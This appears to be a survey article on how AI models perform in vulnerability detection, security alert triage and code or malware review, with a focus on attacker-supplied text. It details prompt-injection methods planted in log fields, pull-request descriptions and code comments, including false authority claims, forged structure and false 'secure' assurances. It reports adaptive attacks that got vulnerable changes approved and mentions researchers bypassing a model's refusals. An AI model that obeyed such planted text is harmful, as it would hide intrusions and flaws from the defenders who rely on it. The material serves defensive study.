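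Most models gave both versions the same verdict more often than chance would explain, which suggests that they were responding to the text the versions share. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2026) similarly reports that a simple classifier using only standard code metrics did as well as state-of-the-art language models, and that changing a metric tended to shift the language models' predictions. *The Semantic Trap* (2026) also warns that a model trained specially for this task may learn which kinds of code tend to have flaws, such as memory management, without learning to recognise the flaws themselves.

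A reasonable objection is that these tests withhold information a human reviewer would want. A function may be safe only because its callers check the input first. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) argues that earlier tests underestimated models for this reason. The older models it covers performed close to guessing when given isolated functions and did better when also given the surrounding code.

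Cichoń and Dmitruk accept that for some of their pairs, nobody could tell which version was vulnerable from the function alone, and they didn't measure how well human experts would do. But they showed that missing context doesn't fully explain the models' poor results. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of open models as the models read the code. On pairs of similar length, it typically ranked the vulnerable version as more suspicious 78% of the time. They ranked six models' own verdicts in the same way, and those verdicts picked the vulnerable version only 50% to 57% of the time across all pairs. However, the classifier relied on code that patches typically add, and it did little better than chance when a patch removed code.

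False alarms are less common on some other test sets. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports false-positive rates of 15% for OpenAI's Codex 5.3, 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 43% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 72 harmless samples. Sonnet caught 92% of real flaws, the most of the three, but Codex caught 82% with about a third as many false alarms. Caution alone can't explain so large a difference. The paper argues for specialised security models, and one of these ranks first in its results.

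### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A report needs the right explanation as well as the right verdict, because a programmer will use the explanation to decide what to change. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a function in which one text-copying command could read past the end of a buffer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called the function vulnerable, but it blamed a different command and praised the faulty one as good practice. A programmer who followed its advice would probably have changed a harmless line and left the vulnerability in place.

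Lu and colleagues gave ten models 114 known vulnerabilities and their patched versions, together with related code from elsewhere in each program. Of the models' 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with a wrong explanation. The share was 34.6% with a plain prompt and 26.1% with one that named the type of weakness to look for. GPT-5 graded the explanations and agreed with human experts on about 95% of a sample of 400.

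Models sometimes flag a vulnerable function without identifying the cause, partly because a model that flags most of what it sees will often be right by accident. With the plain prompt, Llama 3.1 8B flagged over 80% of the vulnerable functions but gave the right cause for fewer than 10%. Every model, including Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, reasoned correctly about both versions in fewer than 30% of pairs.

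The models' explanations also got worse when the code changed in ways that didn't affect the flaws. Lu and colleagues took 100 small artificial programs, renamed variables and added code that did nothing. These changes weren't meant to mislead the models, but with the plain prompt, the average F1 score for correct reasoning fell by about half, from 53 to 27 out of 100.

All ten models are now old, and newer ones seem to do better. HoF-Bench counts a vulnerability as found only if the report identifies the right code path, cause, attack condition and impact. Even small models from 2026 found 36 to 65 of the 95 vulnerabilities within four passes. The grader was another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and no human audited its decisions.

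### Whole programs and newer models

Agents that can search a whole program have an advantage over a model that sees one function, because they can look up the missing context. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, tested two general-purpose coding agents on 24 open-source projects or parts of projects, including sections of Linux. Codex, running GPT-5.4, filed 44 warnings, of which 35 were real flaws and 9 were false. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, filed 131, of which 28 were real and 103 were false. On C and C++ code, 9% of Codex's warnings and 74% of Claude Code's were false. On Java, the shares were 32% and 82%.

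These figures may make Codex look better than it is, because Codex also decided which warnings were real, including its own. People checked 621 of those decisions across all the tools in the study and agreed with 94% of them. On a separate set of 155 known Java vulnerabilities, Claude Code found 82% and Codex found 64%. Both agents did better than the conventional analyser CodeQL, whose warnings on the open-source projects were 86% false for C and C++ and 77% false for Java.

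The agents missed some memory leaks because they didn't recognise a project's own functions for reserving and releasing memory, which large projects often have. When Li and colleagues gave the agents a list of these functions, the share of known leaks Codex found rose from 68% to 90%, and Claude Code's share rose from 80% to 96%.

Galea Curmi and Wilde's results let readers compare successive models from the same developer. They counted a report as false if reviewers rejected it or could not confirm it.

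| Earlier model | Confirmed flaws per run | False reports | Later model | Confirmed flaws per run | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.5 | 6.5% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65 | 20.3% | Claude Opus 5 | 76.5 | 15.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 71.5 | 28.4% | GLM-5.3 | 121 | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (version 0423) | 69 | 26.3% | DeepSeek V4 Pro (version 0813) | 50 | 5.5% |

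The newer GPT, Claude and GLM models found more real flaws, and a smaller share of their reports were false. Flagging more would normally raise both numbers, so these models seem to have become better at telling real flaws from false ones. The newer DeepSeek model filed roughly 22 fewer false reports per run but also found 19 fewer real flaws, which looks more like added caution.

The comparison uses two runs of each model on a single program, with some differences in reasoning effort, and it doesn't include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The false-report rates are lower than a raw scan would produce, because each model first reviewed its own findings and dropped those it judged wrong. This self-review removed many false alarms, but over all 48 runs it also removed about one in ten of the real flaws the models had found.

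The highest precision at scale comes from a system that was available only to selected partners. According to *SoK* (2026), a November survey of AI vulnerability research, the system searched code that experts and automated testing tools had already examined for years, and independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed. That is far better than the results on isolated functions, but it doesn't show how many flaws the system missed.

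## How well does AI read logs and alerts that attackers have helped to write?

An intruder writes part of the log that records the intrusion. Suppose someone probes a company's website for a database flaw. The web server logs the time of each request, the sender's network address, the page requested and the name of the visitor's browser. The server supplies the time itself, but the visitor's software supplies the page address and browser name and can put almost any text in them.

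Security information and event management (SIEM) software then collects the record, along with others from across the organisation, and fixed rules raise an alert if it looks suspicious. An AI assistant receives the alert, sometimes with related records attached and sometimes with tools to search for them. It may return a verdict (close or escalate), a summary for a human analyst, or a recommended action such as disconnecting a machine. If the assistant closes the alert, a person might never look at it.

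Intruders also choose the domain names they look up and, as *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) notes, the names of files in cloud storage. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, point out that prompt injection therefore takes no extra effort. The request that carries the attack can also carry text meant for the model, and the defender's own systems will deliver it. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) notes that the attacker doesn't have to break into the SIEM, the model or an analyst's account.

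### Results without planted text

Models sort alerts well when they have the right evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) gave models two sets of network alerts, one of 100 and one of 35, with a recording of the traffic behind each alert. GPT-5 (August 2025) judged 98% of the larger set and 97% of the smaller set correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) scored 96% and 89%. The smaller set contained only five real attacks, and each model missed one.

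The same models made at least one mistake in most investigations. Jajodia and colleagues also gave them 25 incidents and 229 questions about them, such as which machine had scanned the network or which script had stolen passwords. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 81.7% correct per incident, but it answered every question correctly in only 8 of the 25 incidents. GPT-5 averaged 80.7% and got 5 incidents completely right. GPT-5 rejected some tasks as policy violations until the researchers bypassed its restrictions, so it might do worse in an ordinary deployment.

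Mistakes tended to cluster within incidents. Claude got eight incidents completely right, but it would have got only about four if each incident had nine questions and each answer had an independent 82% chance of being right. Both models failed mainly because some questions depended on others. For example, an agent that failed to extract a malicious file could not answer later questions about it. Faulty commands were the second main cause. The researchers checked consistency only on two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, running each three times. Scores varied little overall, though GPT-4o's varied more on harder tasks.

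Results are much worse when the model has to find the evidence itself. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded company activity through a working SIEM. They gave GPT-4.1 (April 2025) tools to search the surrounding records and 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. They tried five common ways of organising the model's reasoning. The simplest, a single pass with up to three searches, missed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the others missed more. The method that used the most tokens, over six times as many as the single pass, missed 70.2%.

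One cause was that the model treated an empty search result as evidence of safety, even though it may have searched for the wrong thing. Using a method that plans each search from the results of the last, GPT-4.1 dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned records. Asking the model to review its own decisions made the results worse. One form of self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 but changed 132 to wrong.

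Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. The system requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. With the same model, GPT-4.1, it missed 3.1% of attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts. Most of the improvement seems to come from how the first agent gathers evidence. On a sample of 300 alerts, that agent alone caught 92.6% of attacks, the same share as the full system, but raised more false alarms.

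The test was also easier than it looks, because two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A one-line filter escalating every alert from those two rules would have missed 2.2% of attack alerts and raised no false alarms, a better result than the new design's. The study is therefore better evidence of how GPT-4.1 goes wrong than of how well the new design would handle varied attacks. On a second recording, with more kinds of attack, the new design caught 19 of 20 attack alerts.

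An analyst investigating a long intrusion also needs proof of each step. In *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 56 intrusions from published reports and placed them among 16.4 million log records, of which fewer than 0.07% belonged to an attack. They ran eleven models, mostly on ten of the intrusions. On average, the agents retrieved enough records to prove 44.3% of the attack steps that the logs could prove, but they left much of this evidence out of their reports, and the records they cited proved only 25.0%.

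Wang and colleagues also tested agents without the network logs, leaving only the logs from individual computers. The share of provable steps that the agents proved fell by just 1.6 percentage points. But they failed to prove 35.5% of the steps they had proved with the full logs, even though the remaining logs contained the evidence. Newly proved steps offset most of this loss. Each condition was a separate run, so some of this turnover may be the ordinary variation between runs that also affects code scanning.

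The lowest scores come from open-ended threat hunting, in which the agent starts without an alert. Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026), in *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, gave five models 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records at a time and asked for the exact times of all malicious events. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), flagged 3.8% of them. This may understate the model's ability, since an agent that recognises an attack but flags only a few of its events will score low. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models* gives the same model an average of 46%, evidently on a different measure or a later version of the test. No model passed in either account. The benchmark comes from Simbian, a security vendor that Kumar runs.

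Newer models still miss attacks even when the attacker does not try to mislead them. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a company with 200 staff and had Gemini models review the alerts from its conventional detectors in November 2026. The models removed about 90% of the false alarms. But of the 39 attacks that the detectors had caught, Gemini 4 dismissed every alert for 12, and the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite dismissed every alert for 17. Flash-Lite gave the same verdict on all 169 alerts when run again, so repeating the review would not have recovered any of the 17.

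### The log-injection study

In May 2026, Pandey and Bhujang reported tests of how much damage planted text can do when GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, reads logs. For each test they generated 200 log records, 120 malicious and 80 harmless, and added text to one field of every malicious record. The model then classified each record, summarised it or recommended a response. They assumed the attacker knows that a language model will read the logs but doesn't know the model's instructions. The model has no tools, so an attack can only make it give bad advice.

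The researchers used four classes of text:

- Blunt commands tell the model to disregard its instructions.
- False claims of authority pose as notes from senior security staff.
- Forged structure imitates the end of a log or the layout of a finished verdict.
- Disguised commands look like encoded data.

They tested each class on each task with four levels of defence, for 48 conditions in total. With no defence, the record went straight into the prompt. For the simplest defence, they put labels around each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. The other two defences kept those labels and added either a filter that replaced suspicious phrases or a restriction that limited the answer to a few fixed choices.

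The table gives the attack success rate for three of the classes. Disguised commands never worked on any task, with or without a defence.

| Task | Planted text | No defence | Labels | Labels and phrase filter | Labels and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Blunt command | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Classify | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classify | Forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
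| Summarise | Blunt command | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Summarise | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summarise | Forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommend | Blunt command | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| Recommend | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommend | Forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
| **Average, all four classes** | | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |
| **Average, best class for each task** | | 68% | 43% | 26% | 30% |

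Blunt commands never got a malicious record classified as benign, while false claims of authority did so for 68% of malicious records when there was no defence. A team that tested its assistant only with blunt commands would have concluded that it was safe. (A simulated analyst that Pandey and Bhujang had calibrated on earlier research made the opposite mistake, predicting 92% success for blunt commands.)

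Average attack success over all four classes fell from 26.6% to 11.8% under the strongest defence. But that average includes disguised commands, which always failed, and blunt commands, which usually did. An attacker who knew which class worked best would use only that one. I therefore calculated the last row of the table from the most successful class for each task. On that measure, success falls from 68% to 30% with fixed answers and to 26% with the phrase filter. The difference between those two defences could be chance, as the individual rates have margins of error of roughly 7 to 9 points.

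Adding a defence sometimes made attacks more successful. False claims of authority succeeded in 15% of classifications with labels alone and in 33% when the model also had to choose from fixed answers. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that restricting the answers comes too late, because the model has already read the false claim and given it weight. They think that with fewer answers to choose from, the claim more often leads the model to answer "benign".

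Summaries were the most vulnerable output because they can fail in more ways. A classification helps the attacker only if the label is wrong, whereas a summary can leave out the attack, describe it mildly or conclude that nobody needs to act, all without calling the event benign. With forged structure and no defence, 96% of summaries failed, but none was scored as explicitly labelling the event benign. A monitor that only looked for false labels would have missed nearly every successful attack. That count of zero may be slightly too low, since the paper's example of a failed summary describes the event as benign.

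The study tested only one small, old model, using artificial logs that lack the truncated and garbled fields found in real ones. The model read each record separately, whereas an analyst's assistant would usually see several records from the same intrusion. The study also reports no test of malicious records without planted text, though the zeros for disguised commands suggest that the model seldom missed these attacks unaided. The researchers wrote the planted text in advance and did not revise it when it failed.

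### Newer models and attackers who retry

Canale's tests are the closest to a replication on 2026 models, and they include an adaptive adversary. Fixed instructions planted in the logs had almost no effect. They led Flash-Lite to close one case and Gemini 4 to close none, which fits the earlier result for blunt commands.

Canale then had another model write text for the fields an intruder controls, such as a program's file path or the stated reason for a request. The attacking model saw only the verdict and could try again. Without any planted text, Flash-Lite had already closed 19 of the 46 attacks it faced. The attacker got 22% of the rest closed on the first try and 56% within eight tries, for a total of about 34 of 46. Gemini 4 had closed 4 of 28 without planted text. The attacker got 17% of the rest closed on the first try and no more in the next three, for a total of about 8 of 28.

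The text that worked offered a plausible but false reason for the activity, such as approved maintenance, and gave no orders. Telling the model to treat log fields as data helps little here, because a stated reason is part of the data an analyst would want to consider. The assistant could expose a false reason only by checking it against a record the intruder can't alter, such as the organisation's list of approved changes.

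Canale got better results by limiting which alerts the model could close. In the full system, fixed rules sent the most serious alerts straight to analysts. The detectors caught 127 attacks in three simulated periods, and 102 of them reached analysts whatever the model decided. Gemini 4 missed none of the other 25. In three new periods, it missed 4 of the 23 that depended on its verdict, so the first result was partly luck.

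The adaptive attacker tried to hide seven attacks in this system and failed each time. It got Gemini 4 to close two alerts, but in both cases the same attack had set off another alert that the attacker couldn't influence. Seven attacks is a small sample. Even if the attacker's true success rate were one in three, there would be about a 6% chance of it hiding none of the seven.

Planted text is more dangerous when the assistant can act on what it reads. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as agents that diagnose faults from cloud logs and run commands to fix them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026) never ran a planted command exactly as written, while Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) did so in 86.2% of trials. Telling the agents not to carry out fixes reduced the rate to zero for most models, but Llama still ran planted commands in 30.0% of trials.

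Commercial filters helped little. Microsoft's filter detected 1 of the 32 attacks and one of Google's detected none, although both flagged the same text when it appeared outside a log. A security team that tests a filter only on isolated examples may therefore greatly overestimate the protection it provides.

### How poisoned evidence affects a whole investigation

Later steps in an investigation rely on earlier results. The severity label determines how quickly anyone responds, and the summary influences what analysts look for next. Analysts also search other machines for indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the attacker's domain names and file fingerprints. If planted text changes one of these results, later decisions can be wrong even if nobody consults the original record again. *StateFence* (Dai and Guerra-Manzanares, 2026) calls this evidence-chain contamination.

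The tests covered Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 Fast and Qwen3-32B, with 64 poisoned cases per model on each of four tasks: setting severity, summarising, recommending a response and listing indicators. The planted text appeared in alerts, logs, support tickets, retrieved documents or the agent's saved notes. Some attacks split the message across several records so each piece looked harmless.

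Poisoned evidence affected severity labels most. Unprotected models mislabelled 27% to 56% of the poisoned cases. The paper calls these rates "attack success", but they include cases the models would have got wrong anyway. A fairer measure is the share of cases that a model labelled correctly with clean evidence but incorrectly with poisoned evidence, which was 19% to 25%.

Direct instructions damaged severity labels more than any other type of attack, changing 26.6% from right to wrong on average. This seems to contradict the studies in which blunt commands failed, but the difference may be due to where the text appeared. A model may reject a command inside a browser name but follow a similar request in a support ticket, which a colleague would normally write. Messages split across several records were nearly as effective, at 21.9%, and a filter that checks one record at a time would probably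 catch fewer of them.

General filtering can remove evidence that the investigation needs. When Dai and Guerra-Manzanares removed suspicious text but added no other protection, all four models set severity less accurately than with no defence. Filtering hurt the reporting of indicators more, because the suspicious text is often what the agent has to report. On average, the models succeeded in 87.5% of indicator cases without a defence and 46.1% with a broad filter designed for summaries.

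StateFence, the protection Dai and Guerra-Manzanares built, therefore treats each task differently. For severity, fixed rules override the model's label when certain evidence is present. For summaries and responses, it strips out text that looks like instructions, and it blocks drastic actions unless the model cites at least two sources. For indicators, it copies candidates from the original records before any filtering. With this protection, poisoned evidence changed only 2% to 6% of severity labels from right to wrong.

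The researchers also scored severity, indicators and the recommended response together as one workflow. The share of fully successful cases rose from 57.8% without protection to 89.1% with StateFence. The best existing defence they tried reached 70.3%, and the broad filter did worse than no defence, at 46.9%.

This is good evidence that protection should fit the task, but weaker evidence about how errors spread. The model gave its severity label, indicators and recommended response in a single answer, so the test couldn't show whether a mistake in one step caused one in the next. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares acknowledge that they did not isolate how much lost indicators contributed to later errors.

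The severity rules also suit the test unusually well. The researchers wrote them by hand for particular kinds of incident, such as an administrator account that appears to log in from two distant places, and an incident that matches no rule gets no override. StateFence's lead was smaller when GPT-5.4 worked on evidence from public sources. It succeeded in 91.4% of cases, compared with 86.7% for the best alternative. Only 12 cases contained attacks written with the defence in mind, and the attacker could not retry. GPT-5.4 handled 11 of those correctly without StateFence and all 12 with it, a one-case difference that is too small to show how the rules would hold up against someone who had studied them.

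## Can text supplied by an attacker change a verdict on code or malware?

Someone who proposes a change to a program has space to argue for it, whereas an intruder has to fit text for an AI into a log field. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which combines the altered lines with a title and a description, and they often add comments to the code. Reviewers need this information because the altered lines alone may not show whether a change is safe. For example, deleting a check on the length of a user name creates a vulnerability if nothing else checks the length, but it is harmless tidying if another part of the program does. An honest contributor uses the description to explain which case applies.

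A dishonest contributor can give the same explanation for the harmful version. The reviewer could test the explanation by looking for the other check, but the description was supposed to save that effort. Reviewers depend on static analysers in a similar way, because the reports direct them to risky operations and give them a reason to move on when an operation is reported as safe.

### Describing vulnerable code as secure

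Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agrees Too Much*, measured how much a description of code can change a model's verdict when the code stays the same. They used 497 files from open-source projects, 247 with a known vulnerability and 250 in which programmers had fixed one. Half the files had more than 700 lines, and half the fixes changed five lines or fewer. Six models judged every file under five framings: a neutral request, a weak and a strong claim that the code had a flaw, and a weak and a strong claim that it was secure. The strong claims named a type of flaw.

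Claims that the code had a flaw made little difference to most models, which already flagged nearly everything. Claude 3.5 Haiku was erratic, and a hint of a possible flaw lowered its detection rate from 68% to 44%. The strong claim that the code was secure had much larger effects. The table shows the share of files each model flagged. The Claude 4.5 models date from late 2025, and the other four are older.

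| Model | Vulnerable files, neutral | Vulnerable files, "secure" | Patched files, neutral | Patched files, "secure" | Gap, neutral | Gap, "secure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% | 1.7 | 20.6 |
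| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% | 2.7 | 13.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% | 7.7 | 17.6 |

The false assurance cut GPT-4o-mini's detection rate from 97.2% to 3.6%, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 95.7% to 88.8%, a drop too small to be statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini went from flagging almost every file to flagging almost none, but it had barely distinguished vulnerable files from patched ones even with the neutral request, when it also flagged 96.8% of the patched files.

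The gap columns subtract the share of patched files flagged from the share of vulnerable files flagged, so zero again means no skill at telling them apart. All six gaps widened when the models were told that the code was secure. Some of the widening is probably arithmetic, because a model that flags nearly every file must flag both groups at similar rates. Still, the high detection rates under the neutral request mostly reflected the models' willingness to flag files, whether or not they were vulnerable.

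The reasons the models gave support this reading. Alexopoulos and colleagues checked every correct detection by hand. Under the neutral request, the share that did not identify the actual vulnerability ranged from 46% for Opus 4.5 to 71% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The false assurance raised the share that did identify it from 54.0% to 61.5% for Opus and from 42.4% to 58.5% for Sonnet. Multiplying these shares by the detection rates shows that Opus found the actual vulnerability in about 52% of vulnerable files under the neutral request and 55% with the false assurance. Sonnet found it in about 41% and 44%, respectively.

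On balance, these two models lost only detections in which they had misidentified the flaw. That is still a loss in practice, because a warning with a wrong explanation may lead a person to look at the file. GPT-4o-mini did much worse, naming the real flaw in only 8 of the 247 files after the false assurance, down from about 70 or more.

Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, reached a similar conclusion after testing eight models with three kinds of context. The wording of the task had the largest average effect (33.2%), followed by an earlier verdict on the code (23.5%) and the author's reputation (18.4%). The context changed how often the models flagged code, but precision barely changed. Models often switched from "safe" to "vulnerable" without finding the vulnerability.

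The wording of the task mattered most, but the organisation that runs the reviewer normally writes it, so an outside contributor has less control over it than over the other two signals. The effects were 1.3 to 2 times as large for flaws that require reasoning about what the code means as for flaws with a recognisable surface pattern. A contributor who wants to hide a flaw would presumably prefer the first kind anyway.

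### The dispute over misleading comments

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) found that misleading comments had almost no effect on whether models detected vulnerabilities. Thornton wrote 100 short programs, each with one vulnerability, and tested eight models on versions without comments and versions with comments that falsely described the code as safe. Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) found 95% of the flaws without comments and 94% with them, and GPT-5.2 (December 2025) went from 93% to 92%. The change was not statistically significant for any model, including three open-weight models that found only 53% to 72% of the flaws without comments.

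Across all eight models, a model found a flaw only without the comments in 48 cases and only with them in 53. Thornton ran each combination once, so ordinary variation between runs could account for most of these changes. More elaborate deceptions, such as fake records of a security review, did no better on the 30 programs where Thornton tried them.

But the test could have missed a modest effect. If the comments had made a model miss five flaws and helped it find none, the result would still not have been statistically significant (p = 0.063). Real files are also harder than these programs, which were typically 15 to 60 lines long and contained only flaws that static analysers can detect. Since every program was vulnerable, the test could not measure a false-positive rate.

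*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) describes a study called ALIBI in which false safety claims in comments helped code evade AI detectors. Much of the disagreement with Thornton seems to come from differences in the adversary. Thornton's adversary writes the comments once and never sees how the reviewer responds. Thornton expressly excludes adaptive adversaries, who change the attack after seeing the response.

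Alexopoulos and colleagues tested both kinds of adversary on the same targets. In private copies of 20 real projects, they proposed changes that reintroduced 33 vulnerabilities the projects had fixed. Two widely used AI reviewers, Claude Code (running Claude 4.5 models) and CodeRabbit (a commercial product), judged the changes. When the description only listed the altered files, Claude Code rejected 16 of 17 changes and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of 16.

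False claims fixed in advance hardly helped attackers. In 264 tests, they led the reviewer to approve only one change that it had rejected with the bland description, and the reviewer rejected that change in all five repeat reviews. The claims sometimes backfired. For example, Claude Code approved one harmful change with the bland description but rejected it when the description made a false claim, because it detected that the code did the opposite. These results agree with Thornton's. However, an adaptive adversary eventually got 32 of the 33 changes approved.

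Chance alone would not have produced this result. When the researchers resubmitted each rejected change ten times with the bland description, Claude Code approved 7 of 160 submissions and CodeRabbit approved 11 of 130. Those approvals came from only two changes per reviewer, and the other 25 changes were never approved.

Thornton's result is therefore good evidence about a contributor who adds a false comment without knowing how the reviewer will respond, but weak evidence about one who can study the reviewer. Open-source projects have more reason to worry about the second kind, because many publish the configuration of their review tools. A company with a private reviewer may be closer to Thornton's case, at least when the attacker is an outsider.

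Removing the attacker's text before the review restored detection in 28 of the 32 affected cases. Alexopoulos and colleagues first removed the pull request's description, and the reviewers again detected the problem in 16 cases. Also removing the code comments and the commit message, a short note that programmers save with each change, restored detection in 12 more. The remaining four had passed review even with the bland description, three of them because of a separate bug in CodeRabbit.

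Removing the description alone fixed 12 of 17 cases for Claude Code but only 4 of 15 for CodeRabbit, so a team that filters only the description may get much less protection than it expects. The adversary had no chance to adapt to the removal. The researchers tested it only on harmful changes, so its effect on honest contributors is unknown.

Thornton advises against removing comments because doing so lowered DeepSeek Chat's detection rate from 93% to 89%. This evidence is weak, since DeepSeek Chat also scored 89% on the versions that never had comments, and Thornton's own test found that the same four-point difference could easily be due to chance. The user-name example gives a better reason for caution. A reviewer who never sees the description may object to a sound change because its justification is elsewhere in the program.

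### Reassuring reports from other tools

Thornton found that the most effective defence was to give the model a static analyser's findings to check. With this help, four commercial models detected 96.9% of the flaws overall. But static analysers could detect every flaw in that collection, so the test did not cover cases where the analyser misses a flaw or wrongly reports that an operation is safe.

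Liu and Gao tested how wrong reports affect models. They built an analyser for C and C++ that lists a function's risky operations, the checks that protect each one, and any protection that seems to be missing. They then gave models vulnerable and patched functions with either true or false notes about the same operations. The false notes were either false assurances, which listed the missing check as present in a vulnerable function, or false alarms, which listed a patched function's check as missing. A careful reader could disprove either kind from the function's code.

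False assurances did more damage than false alarms. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat model detected 75% of vulnerable functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances. Liu and Gao later tested seven more models. False assurances lowered detection by 19 percentage points for both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, 14 for Qwen3.7-Flash and 13 for Qwen3.7-Max, and the other three models showed no significant drop. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 set-ups, and they raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on patched functions from 67% to 79%.

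Liu and Gao's explanation is that the model looks for a check when warned that it is missing, but stops looking when assured that it exists. In its answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When the researchers asked it to verify each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could have disputed more of the assurances than it did.

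The finding that false alarms are harmless may be partly misleading, because deepseek-chat seems to reject warnings in general. In the same verification test, it also rejected 45% of the true warnings, compared with 2% of the true assurances. This tendency helps when the warning is false, as it always was in the false-alarm test, but it would hurt a team that uses the model to decide which of an analyser's warnings to act on.

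Checking the notes in a separate step made deepseek-chat less vulnerable to false assurances. On new functions with such notes, its detection rate rose from 54% to 66% when it first received a list of claims that the code contradicted. Qwen-Plus rose from 78% to 84%, which could have been due to chance. Instructions within the main prompt were less dependable. One rewording raised detection by 18 points on the functions that the researchers had used to select it, but by only 7 points on new ones, which was not significant.

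True notes hardly helped either, raising overall accuracy by about two points in the two set-ups where the researchers measured this effect. Thornton may have found a larger benefit because the task was easier, as the analyser's warning often named the flaw that the model had to find.

An outside contributor usually can't edit the analyser's report, but the model may accept a forged one if nothing verifies where it came from. In a simulated review system, Shahriar and colleagues combined a fabricated scan report with false information about a code change. This caused a model to miss up to 97% of the vulnerabilities it had previously detected, and standard instructions to ignore such context did not solve the problem.

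### Malware that is hard to read

Malware rarely comes with a description or trustworthy comments. An analyst often has only the compiled program and uses a decompiler, a tool that reconstructs approximate source code from machine instructions. The malware's author can make this code harder to understand through obfuscation, which changes a program's form but not what it does.

*Digital Camouflage* (Böke and Torka, 2025) tested obfuscation applied by a compiler, the software that turns source code into a runnable program. The test set was 40 ordinary C functions, 20 vulnerable and 20 safe, although the paper's subtitle refers to malware detection. Each model judged every function three times, and the majority verdict counted.

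| Model | Vulnerable functions flagged, before | Vulnerable functions flagged, after | Safe functions flagged, before | Safe functions flagged, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 80% | 25% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 80% | 40% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70% | 90% | 40% | 70% |

Böke and Torka's results mostly contradict their claim that obfuscation made the models miss more vulnerabilities. Gemini and Claude flagged more of the vulnerable functions after obfuscation, and GPT-4o flagged only one fewer. All three also flagged many more of the safe functions. GPT-4o's performance declined most. It had flagged vulnerable functions far more often than safe ones, but after obfuscation it flagged both at nearly the same rate.

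Unfamiliar code therefore seems to have made these models suspicious, which is the opposite of a false assurance's effect. An attacker gains less from this than from a missed detection, though many false alarms can still hide a real one. Each function accounts for five percentage points, so the smaller differences mean little. The results also may not apply to malware.

File size may be a greater obstacle to detecting real malicious code than text supplied by an attacker. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports tests of seven unnamed models on 100 scripts that customers had used for malicious or abusive purposes on Cloudflare's network. The models detected nearly all scripts smaller than 500 kilobytes but only 12% to 18% of those larger than 3 megabytes, which contained a little harmful code among large amounts of ordinary library code.

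### Text written for the AI analyst

Cloudflare ran those tests because in March 2026 it had found scripts with thousands of lines of comments assuring AI reviewers that the code was safe. Its researchers added similar notices to the malicious scripts. Twenty notices lowered one low-cost model's detection rate from 90% to 67%, while 1,000 notices raised another's to 91%, apparently because so much reassurance looked suspicious. With very large numbers of notices, some leading models failed to return a verdict in the required format, so a system that blocks a script only after receiving a clear verdict could let it through.

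Cloudflare also reports that detection was lowest when the notices made up a tiny share of the file, at 53% compared with 67% without notices. File size could explain some of this, because the same number of notices takes up a smaller share of a large file, and the models did badly on large files with or without notices.

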